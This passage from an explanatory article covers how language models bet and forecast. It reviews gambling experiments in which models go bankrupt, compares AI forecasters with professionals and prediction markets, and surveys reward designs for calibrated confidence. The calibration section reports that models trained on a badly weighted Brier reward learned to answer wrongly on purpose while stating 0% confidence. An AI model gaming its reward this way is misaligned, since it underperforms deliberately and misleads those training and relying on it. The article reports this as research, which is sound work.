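| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Some of these prompts left out the odds, but stating them did not stop the models from betting. When the prompt included both the payout and the chance of winning, LLaMA went bankrupt in 79% of the games in which it chose the stake, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 32%. Lee and colleagues found that bankruptcies were generally more common with longer prompts. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that gave the full odds had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower than those that did not.

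The larger range of stakes could explain much of the difference between the two versions. A model that bets $10 goes broke only after a long run of losses, but a model that bets $100 goes broke after one. The researchers therefore had three of the models play both versions with the same maximum stake. The model had to stake the maximum every time in one version and could stake less in the other.

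Models that could choose their stake still went bankrupt more often, by between 7 and 45 percentage points depending on the maximum stake. They made smaller bets but played for longer. Some of the gap arose because models often refused to play when the fixed stake was large. GPT-4o mini, for example, bet in only 36% of the games with a fixed $70 stake. But Gemini 2.5 Flash played every $70 game in both versions, and went bankrupt in 20% of those with a fixed stake and 62% of those where it could choose.

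Bankruptcy also depended heavily on the prompt, which in these games included all five additions. Without any of them, two of the three models never went bankrupt in either version.

A further experiment with LLaMA helps explain the effect. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the stake was fixed at $70, in 5% when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake every round. Lee and colleagues attribute the jump to loss chasing, or betting to win back one's losses.

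The option of a smaller bet may be a better explanation. After losing $70, a model with a fixed stake had to either stop or bet its remaining $30, and LLaMA usually stopped. A model that could revise its stake could also continue with a few dollars. The small risk of each bet may have made it more likely to continue, but many small losses can also empty a bankroll. LLaMA's average stake was lowest in the version with the most bankruptcies.

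### Is it addiction?

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe behaviour that resembles clinical signs of problem gambling, such as losing control of bet sizes, chasing losses and raising goals during play. They do not claim that models experience craving or withdrawal.

Their evidence of loss chasing is weaker than it first appears, because their measure can rise when the bet doesn't. They measure the stake as a share of the remaining money, and after a loss this share rose by 58% on average when models could choose their stakes. But a model that stakes $40 of its $100, loses, and stakes $40 again has raised the share by 67% without raising its bet. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the measure as exposure to risk after a loss. They also searched the models' reasoning for phrases about recovering losses, which became more common in five of the six models when the models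 could choose their stakes. They did not have people check that the phrases found by the keyword search were really about recovering losses.

The evidence that models changed their goals is clearer. In a separate game, the models chose between leaving and taking one of three gambles that lose money on average. Telling them to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, with nearly all of the increase in four of the six models. By a strict count, models raised their stated targets in 25% to 37% of these games. However, they could reach a target above their current balance only by gambling, so the instruction gave them a reason to continue.

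The researchers also examined the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma. They calculated how each model's activity differed between bold and cautious bets, and added that difference to its activity in new rounds. Both models then staked more. This is evidence that the difference influences bet size, but the same result would be just as possible in a model that gambled sensibly.

"Addiction" is too strong a word for most of these results, because a short instruction often changed the behaviour. When the prompt explained that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best, the bankruptcy rate with freely chosen stakes fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma. This looks more like a failure to work out or apply the expected value than a compulsion to gamble. LLaMA improved too, but it still went bankrupt in 47% of its games with this prompt, down from 82%.

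## Betting on real events: models against forecasters and markets

KellyBench replayed a past football season. In other tests, models predict future outcomes, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Researchers compare these predictions with those of skilled people, or with prices on prediction markets, where traders bet on such outcomes.

### Why past questions are a poor test

Questions about past events are quicker to score, but, as with KellyBench, a model may have read about the results in training. Using only events from after its training data ended prevents this, but web searches can still reveal the answers. A good forecaster needs recent news, and a search about a past event can return pages written or updated afterwards. For example, a profile of an election candidate may reveal that she won by describing her as the senator.

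Several papers claim, based on past questions, that language models beat superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with unusually good forecasting records. The forecasting site Metaculus, in its review *AI forecasting in 2026*, does not consider these results conclusive, because many of the papers report problems with leaks.

No model can have seen the answer to a question about the future during training, as Epoch AI points out in describing ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions. The drawback is that a system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only 50 days after it enters, and its developer may have a better one by then.

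### Scoring one forecaster against another

A Brier score depends on how hard the questions were, so it is difficult to interpret alone. In FutureEval, its series of tournaments for AI systems, Metaculus compares two forecasters on the same questions. If the event happens, the bots' head-to-head score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If it does not happen, the formula uses the two probabilities that it would not. A score above zero favours the bots.

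One question was whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. Metaculus reports that the professionals forecast a 78% chance and the bots 20%. Musk did not attend, so the bots scored 100 × ln(0.80/0.22), or about 129. If he had attended, they would have scored about −136.

These scores also measure what a Kelly bettor could win. Suppose the professionals offered fair odds based on their 78%, and someone used the bots' 20% to bet against them. Full Kelly staking would have multiplied that person's bankroll by 0.80/0.22, or about 3.6. Over many such bets, an average score of 1 point corresponds to bankroll growth of about 1% per question.

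### Professionals against bots

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals outscored the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The table shows this result with those of earlier seasons.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
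| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (estimated from the p-value) |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time (*p* = 0.935). But the data are also consistent with a professional lead of six points, which would be worth a lot to a bettor, so they do not prove that the teams are equally good. The improvement since mid-2025 is much clearer than the small change from spring to summer, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.784).

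Metaculus designed the contest to keep the comparison fair. According to its spring report, *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison.

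Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

In 2024, the public's median forecast beat every language model on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. A year later, the public had fallen to 22nd place. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that models would close it in November 2026.

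In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, followed closely by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

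ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. The superforecasters' score is far below a perfect 100. It corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, which someone could get by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

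The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024, and the newest systems have answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the models are being compared with human performance at a single point in time. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

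### Why the contests give different verdicts

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Models are well suited to the generated questions because they can look up many past values and work out how often an outcome usually occurs. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on the generated questions in May 2026, before any had done so on the market questions.

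Question type mattered in FutureEval too. In spring, the bots scored −2.51 against the professionals on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but 3.47 on numerical ones. The samples were small, but these figures suggest that the bots could have won that season if more of the questions had been numerical.

The choice of which bots to combine can also make the same season look like a near tie or a clear human win. A median can cancel some individual mistakes but not those that most bots share, and weak bots can pull it in the wrong direction. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while the ten-bot team scored −1.25. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

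People did better in the individual rankings. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, and nine did in spring. These rankings use total scores, so skipping questions can lower a forecaster's rank. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question, which would have placed it fifth among professionals and bots together if they had been ranked by average. It came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average was also much less certain than the professionals', so the total may have been the better measure.

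In the Metaculus Cup, anyone can enter, human or bot. In summer 2025, a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first time a bot had reached the top ten. In a news report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), Wilson cautions that there were only 60 questions and that most of the entrants were amateurs.

A year later, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the standings on 20 August, before the tournament had ended (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters bots, but still compares the results to an exhibition match. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is less cautious and cites a September report on the Cup in The Economist as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters.

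FutureEval is better evidence for that comparison because selected professionals answered the same questions at the same time as the bots. Its results suggest that the two teams performed about equally well, and that the best individual professionals did better than the best individual bots.

### Plain models and forecasting systems

The strongest entrants are more elaborate than ordinary chatbots. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%.

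Metaculus also enters simpler bots, which give different models the same short prompt. Most also get help from a summary of the news and from combining five answers. One of these bots came first in early 2025, and another came second out of 96 the following quarter. By spring 2026, the best of them came 18th out of 173.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good research tools and procedures are worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In July 2026, Alexander noted that this estimate was about nine months old and that some people in the field thought it too low. His own November estimate was six months. The difference is large on ForecastBench, where Harford gives plain models just over 61 on the index, about 8 points below the best systems. The corresponding Brier scores are about 0.15 for plain models and 0.097 for the best systems.

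The extra machinery still depends on a good model. The ten best outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. Longer reasoning also seems to help. Metaculus tested eight models at two reasoning settings, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average score against the other simple bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

### When the price already holds the information

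A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price in dollars is the probability at which buying it breaks even, before fees. As with bookmakers' odds, an accurate forecast yields no profit on average if the price already reflects it.

Suppose a market sells 100 contracts at 70 cents, of which 70 pay out $1, and another 100 at 30 cents, of which 30 pay out $1. A forecaster who gives 70% to the first group and 30% to the second is perfectly calibrated and can tell the groups apart. But every contract costs what this forecaster thinks it is worth, so the forecaster can't expect to profit by trading.

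Another forecaster gives 50% to all 200 events. These forecasts are also calibrated, since 100 of the events happen. They imply that every contract is mispriced by 20 cents, so the forecaster expects to make $40 by buying the cheap contracts and betting against the expensive ones. Each of these two sets of bets costs $30 and returns $30, so the profit is zero. With a fee of 2 cents per contract, the forecaster would lose $4.

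A trader can also earn a high return with forecasts nearly identical to the market's. For example, a trader might copy the market price on 190 of 200 questions but know that the other ten contracts, which sell for 30 cents, each have a 60% chance of paying out. Buying one of each of those ten costs $3 and returns $6 on average. Across all 200 questions, the trader's expected Brier score is better than the market's by only 0.0045.

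This matters for ForecastBench because it includes a market price with each market question. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, Dominus (2026) calculates that a system could score 70.9 on these questions by repeating that price. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better. ForecastBench's own simple bots typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is close to the score for always answering 50%. A respectable score on market questions may therefore come mostly from the price provided.

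Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, both above the copying score. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, a price ten days newer than the one in the question. After correction for the number of comparisons, 442 entries were reliably worse than this newer price and none was reliably better.

Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters beat the newer price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. This argument is weak in Cassi's case, because the institute had singled it out for topping the same leaderboard. A better test would use only questions that closed after the institute's report.

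Researchers can also simulate trades. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* describes Prophet Arena, which tests models on live market questions and compares their forecasts with the market price. Every model gets the same news and prices, so differences between models come from how they use the information rather than how well they search. The paper covers 1,367 events that ended by October 2025 and reports small calibration errors and promising returns for many models.

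Because the models could see the prices, some of their good calibration may have come from the market. Simulated returns are a better test of independent skill, since copying the price earns nothing. But these returns rest on the assumption that someone could have bought at the recorded price.

The number of questions can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 1,367 events contain 72,136 yes-or-no markets, because an event such as the basketball championship has one market per team. If 30 equally rated teams compete, a forecaster who knows nothing about basketball can give each a 1 in 30 chance and get a Brier score of 0.032. The results for the 30 teams also depend on one another, so they are much weaker evidence than the results of 30 unrelated questions.

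According to the paper, models took in new information more slowly than markets as an event approached its end. A slow forecaster will often be less extreme than the price, and this caution can lead to reckless bets. Suppose late news raises the chance of an event to 95%, and the price follows, but a model's forecast stays at 80%. A bet against the event then costs 5 cents but is worth 20 cents according to the model's forecast. A Kelly bettor using that forecast would stake 16% of the bankroll on it. Because the bet is only fair, repeatedly betting this way would shrink the bankroll by about 9% per bet in the long run.

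### Reported profits

Alexander reports that a founder of Preseen told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rises or falls. Alexander believes both claims, but they come from companies that sell forecasts.

Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000, which would take average growth of more than 5% a day. At fair odds, the average bankroll stays at $35 whatever the strategy, so we would expect at most about one bettor in 57,000 to get there by luck. But many people bet on prediction markets, and those who lose $35 are unlikely to report it at a conference, so luck could still explain a win that is reported.

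Preseen's tournament results are separate evidence that it can forecast. One of its bots came second in FutureEval's spring bot tournament, and de Neufville reports that the company came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. These results make a profit more believable but give little indication of its size.

*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports an outside test in which the startup, Samaya, forecast company earnings more accurately than analysts in 40 of 50 cases. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance of doing at least this well would be about 1 in 84,000. But large companies usually report earnings slightly above analysts' estimates, so a program that added a little to every estimate might also win most of the time. Investors know about this pattern too, and a more accurate earnings forecast makes money only if the share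 price does not already reflect it.

To confirm a trading profit, an independent auditor would need complete records of every account the company used, including any it closed after losses. The records should show the time, price and size of each trade, and any fees, deposits and withdrawals. If one or two bets made most of the money, the profit would be weak evidence of skill. For a stock portfolio, the auditor would also need to know how much the company borrowed and whether it took risks that happened to pay off in that period.

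The record also has to be long. Suppose a trader pays 50 cents each for contracts that pay out $1 52% of the time, for an average profit of 2 cents. Each contract gains or loses 50 cents, so it takes about 2,400 independent bets before the expected profit is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The company should also announce the account and the strategy before trading starts, because otherwise it can run several strategies and report only the one that worked.

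## Training models to give honest odds and act on them

The models in earlier sections often overestimated their chances and then ignored the odds when they chose. Training may partly cause both problems. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

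Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing can therefore only help, as on most tests of language models. The reward also ignores the model's stated confidence, so claiming 100% carries no penalty.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence

One remedy is to reward the stated probability with a proper scoring rule, but if that is the only reward, the model can do best by giving wrong answers on purpose. The table shows the expected reward when a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. The Brier score is negated, so higher is better in every column.

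| What the model does | Right answers only | Brier score only | Both added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer and states 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gives its best answer and states 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gives a wrong answer on purpose and states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues add the two rewards together. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated probability, the reward is

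*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model states a probability *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model maximises this by choosing the answer with the highest *p* and stating *q* = *p*, for an expected reward of *p*². It still has no reason to abstain, since *p*² is never below zero. But it now honestly reports how likely its guess is to be right, and a user can apply the break-even rule to that probability.

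This reward is equivalent to a set of small bets on the answer, one for every break-even probability *t* between 0 and 1. Each bet wins 2(1 − *t*) if the answer is right and loses 2*t* if it is wrong. A model that states *q* accepts every bet that breaks even below *q*. Added up, these bets win 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and lose *q*² for a wrong one, as in the formula above. Stating too high a *q* means accepting bets that lose on average, and stating too low a *q* means turning down bets that win on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that other weightings of the bets also reward both honesty and effort. They build their bets from the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers.

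If the Brier score counts twice as much as correctness, an honest answer has an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%. On questions this hard, the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence, which gives a reward of zero.

Tan and colleagues found that models do learn this trick. They trained a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on several sets of questions. Rewarding only right answers gave 95% accuracy on easy problems from one set of maths questions, but rewarding only the Brier score reduced it to below 0.1%. With the double-weighted Brier score, accuracy fell to almost zero on a second maths set. On questions about short texts, it fell from 21% to 10% for the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% for the easiest. Accuracy on the first maths set hardly changed, so a model doesn't always learn the trick when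 the reward encourages it.

### Calibration before and after

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other tasks, including maths and trivia.

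| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Training with the combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task, with little loss of accuracy. On other tasks, the error was less than half that of the model rewarded only for right answers, but at 21 points it was still large enough to lead to many bad bets.

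Ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration in these results, as the researchers say, but only on tasks the model wasn't trained on. On the trained task, calibration error fell from 53 to 37 points because the model got more answers right. It was still wrong 37% of the time, which matches its calibration error, so it must have claimed close to 100% confidence in almost every answer.

Asking that overconfident model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its error by only 3 points. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 9 points even without such an analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

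In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) treat confidence as a betting game, in which stating higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. The reward is ln(*q*) for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is −0.67 when it states 60% and −0.98 when it states 90%.

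The reward corresponds exactly to the result of a bet. A Kelly bettor who gives an answer probability *q* of being right, and can bet for or against it at even odds, multiplies the bankroll by 2*q* if the answer is right and by 2(1 − *q*) if it is wrong. The logarithms of these factors are the two rewards plus a constant. A bettor who is certain and wrong loses the whole bankroll, and the corresponding reward is minus infinity, so the researchers limit how close *q* can come to 0 or 1.

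To keep the model from making deliberate mistakes, one method has it answer first and then trains only its statement of confidence. For Llama 3 8B, this cut the calibration error on trivia questions from 35 points to 2, with accuracy unchanged at 63%. The method also greatly reduced the error of four other small models, to between 3 and 15 points.

The results on new subjects were mixed. Without further training, the Llama model's error on medical exam questions fell from 45 points to 11. On common-sense questions it went from 28 to 29, although the model became somewhat better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

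### Learning from resolved forecasts

The Brier score is safe to use alone for yes-or-no forecasts, because the model can't change the outcome by answering differently and so has no way to make a deliberate mistake. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies this distinction in training a model on about 50,000 questions generated from news. It uses the combined reward for questions that need a written answer and the Brier score alone for yes-or-no questions.

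Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events whose outcomes were already known. For each question, the model saw only articles from before a cutoff date. On 965 other questions, training with the Brier score improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. Training with the logarithmic score did almost as well and cut the calibration error from 11 points to 4.

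Giving every question a probability of 28.5%, the share that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.204. The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original did, so part of their improvement may come from learning that such events usually don't happen. That lesson would mislead them on questions where most events do happen. But the model trained with the Brier score also got better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. Given one of each, it assigned the higher probability to the one that happened 75% of the time, up from 72%.

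The researchers also tried three other proper scoring rules. All five reward honesty but penalise particular errors to different degrees. One rule, which concentrates on errors near 50%, left a calibration error of nearly 10 points. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller differences could be chance.

In those experiments, the model was given its news articles. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained GLM-4.5-Air both to search for evidence and to forecast from it. They used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket and had the model forecast most of them on several dates, using only news available by each date. On two benchmarks of later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 and from 0.612 to 0.528. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771 on the first benchmark. These scores add up the squared errors for all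 possible outcomes, so they are not comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues.

To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles. The trained model's score was better by about 0.06. When they kept the forecasting model the same and switched to the articles the trained model had found, the score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from the trained model being better at turning evidence into probabilities. Its score was better by 0.035 even without articles, which suggests that it had also learned more sensible default forecasts.

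Training improved the model's forecasts a lot, but they were still much worse than the crowd's. The model's average log score was 0.40 below the crowd's, compared with 0.73 below before training. A Kelly bettor who used the trained model's forecasts to bet at the crowd's odds would lose about 33% of the bankroll per question in the long run, down from about 52% before training.

Even a proper scoring rule can produce dishonest forecasts if the training algorithm distorts it. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model attempt each question several times and favours the attempts that beat the group's average. The standard version also divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Ye and colleagues show that this division can change the probability the model learns to report.

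Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's attempts cluster around 80%. A small change in the forecast moves the Brier score about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, because the error is 0.8 instead of 0.2. This difference keeps the forecasts honest, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. The training then pushes the model towards about 94%, according to the researchers' formula. In their experiments, leaving out the division improved the probabilities but didn't significantly change how often the model's top choice was right.

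The best test would use events that are still undecided during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports that accuracy generally rose over eight consecutive days of training on live questions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the model trained on 50,000 news questions had not been tested with real money or in expert tournaments.

### A penalty for contradictions

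All these rewards depend on knowing the correct answer. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a training signal that doesn't. The model gives probabilities for a set of logically related events, and training penalises it in proportion to the profit that a Dutch book against those probabilities would guarantee.

The penalty changes smoothly with the model's answers, so even small improvements lower it. It is zero only when the answers are coherent, so a model can't avoid it by following only some of the rules. Andrews and Sarkar add that a computer can calculate the penalty exactly, which may make training less noisy than it would be with a reward estimated by another model.

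A model can remove its contradictions without becoming more accurate. Suppose it gives rain a 60% chance and a dry day 50%, and the true chance of rain is 60%. Changing the answers to 55% and 45% brings the penalty to zero, and so does changing them to 100% and 0%. The first change improves the expected Brier score, averaged over the two forecasts, from 0.245 to 0.2425, while the second worsens it to 0.40. The penalty alone does not favor the better correction.

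Andrews accepts this and recommends the penalty only as a supplement to other training signals. Proper scores on resolved questions could keep forecasts accurate while the penalty covers questions without answers. This is a proposal, and neither of Andrews's papers includes a training experiment.

Rewarding accuracy may reduce contradictions anyway. Andrews cites evidence that training on forecasting outcomes made a model more consistent, although nothing in the reward required it. Damani and colleagues added up their model's confidence in different answers to the same question, only one of which could be right. The totals clustered around 100% on the trained task but exceeded 100% on other tasks.

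### Training the decision itself

A model that gives honest probabilities may still make bad decisions. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to teach six small models to act on their probabilities. The models were three versions each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

The researchers turned records from 20 public datasets into short descriptions, with ten cases from each. The subjects included loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. In one case, a 27-year-old student has failed every course so far, and the model must decide whether to intervene with academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and missing a student who drops out costs 1,000. The model should act when its probability reaches

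*p*\* = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost) = 100 / 1,100 = 9.1%.

This is the break-even rule again, with the false-alarm cost as the amount risked. Five pairs of costs set *p*\* at 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% and 91%, and eight framings presented each choice in different words. The prompts never included *p*\* itself. The table shows one framing of each type when *p*\* is 91%.

| Type | Framings | Example |
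|---|---|---|
| Protection | Intervention, insurance | Pay 100 to avoid a possible loss of 110 |
| Gamble | Betting, trading | Stake 100 to win 10 |
| Sure payment or conditional one | Contingency fee, holding out for a better price | Give up a sure 100 for 110 if the event happens |
| Relative sizes only | Ratio of losses, ratio of rewards | A false alarm is 10 times as costly as a miss |

Yamin and colleagues first asked each model for a probability five times without mentioning a decision, and averaged the answers. In a new session, they presented the decision and asked for both a probability and an action. This let them measure two mistakes separately. *Belief distortion* is the change in the model's probability once it sees the stakes, which should be zero because the evidence is the same. *Belief-conditional decision error* is how often the action contradicts the probability in the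 same reply. If the threshold for acting is 50%, a model that moves from 30% to 60% after seeing the stakes and then acts has a badly distorted belief but makes no decision error.

Before training, when the models had to answer without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probability. The stakes also shifted those probabilities by about 16 to 24 percentage points, after adjusting for ordinary variation between answers.

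The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action it implied. They did not use real outcomes as targets, so the training could make decisions more consistent but was not designed to make the probabilities more accurate. Direct answers improved for every model, and the shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points.

Training with written calculations worked even better. After it, the largest Gemma and the two larger Qwen models gave contradictory answers less than 2% of the time on familiar framings. The weaker models improved much more than these three, which already had error rates of only 5% to 8% before training when prompted to reason step by step.

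### When a payoff is missing

People often make real decisions without a full list of the costs. Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of their prompts and replaced them with irrelevant details of the same length, such as how many minutes an intervention takes. The model had to identify any missing cost and decide only if it had both.

Before fine-tuning, models that answered directly identified the situation correctly only 11% to 43% of the time. They could have scored 50% by always replying that nothing was missing, so they must also have reported missing costs in some complete cases. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 85% for the smallest Gemma and at least 93% for the others, but the fine-tuned models still chose the wrong action in 12% to 27% of the complete cases.

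The researchers therefore divided the work between two fine-tuned copies of each model. The first checks whether both costs are present and stops if either is missing. Otherwise, it passes the case to the second, which calculates and decides. For five of the six models, the pair handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly, meaning consistently with the model's own probability. A single fine-tuned copy giving direct answers handled 78% to 94% correctly across all six models. The pair did slightly worse than the single copy for the smallest Gemma.

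### A rule or a format?

Tang and Kejriwal's fine-tuned models did much worse when coins replaced cards, although the bet was the same. Yamin and colleagues checked for a similar failure by keeping five of the 20 subjects out of training. They also repeated the training eight times, leaving out a different pair of framings each time.

Models trained to answer directly made decisions almost as well on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones, with an error rate at most three percentage points higher. A model that had learned to make decisions about loan defaults could also make them about a subject it had never trained on, which is good evidence that it had not just memorized cases.

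Every model did worse on framings it hadn't seen in training. The drop was smaller if training had included the other framing of the same type, such as trading when the test was betting. When the researchers removed a whole type of framing from training, the direct-answer models contradicted their own probabilities 16% to 43% of the time, which was still less often than before training.

The examples in the table suggest a reason. In the bet, *p*\* is the stake divided by the stake plus the winnings, or 100/110. The same formula would give 100/210, or 48%, for the insurance, where the right threshold is 91%. A high probability also favours paying the certain insurance premium but turning down the certain fee. A model that had memorised a calculation for each type would make mistakes like these, while one that compared the expected values of the two options would not.

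The models trained with written calculations provide stronger evidence of memorised methods. On types of framing absent from their training, one Gemma and two Qwen models did worse than they had before fine-tuning, when they were simply told to reason step by step. Their training examples used a fixed calculation for each framing, which may have displaced a more general method that the models could already use.

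Keeping the probability steady showed the opposite pattern. In the models that answered directly, unfamiliar framings increased belief distortion by at most two points, but unfamiliar subjects doubled or tripled it. These models may have partly learned what probabilities to give for each subject, instead of learning to ignore the stakes when judging the evidence.

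## Questions whose answers are hard to check

To settle a bet, someone has to establish who won. Many of the questions people ask language models are never settled, or are settled too late to help. This happens for four main reasons, and each calls for a different substitute for settlement.

| Why the answer is hard to check | Example | What can replace settlement |
|---|---|---|
| It comes late | Will sea levels rise by half a metre by 2100? | The forecaster's record on short-term questions, or later forecasts |
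| It costs a lot to verify | Does this large program contain a security flaw? | Checks on a random sample, or a cheaper judge |
| It depends on something that may never happen | Would a tax cut that nobody has passed raise employment? | Refunds if the condition fails, experiments or simulations |
| Experts disagree about what would count as an answer | Was a particular war justified? | A judge's verdict, or comparison with other forecasters |

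Delay distorts market prices. A contract with a 90% chance of paying £1 in ten years is worth only about 55p today to a trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, so its price understates the probability. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines markets that pay interest on such contracts, using ten copies of GPT-5.2 as traders. In pilot runs, traders instructed to avoid risk mostly stayed out of the market, so the main experiment excluded them.

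If answers can be checked but checking takes a lot of work, checking a random sample can preserve the incentive to be honest. Suppose a tester picks one forecast in 20 at random, after the model has answered, and multiplies its score by 20. The model's expected score is the same as if the tester had checked every forecast, although its actual score depends more on luck.

### Whether a good record carries over

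AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. This is good evidence of how well they would answer harder questions only if the two kinds of question are similar. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander lists several kinds of harder question for which that similarity is doubtful.

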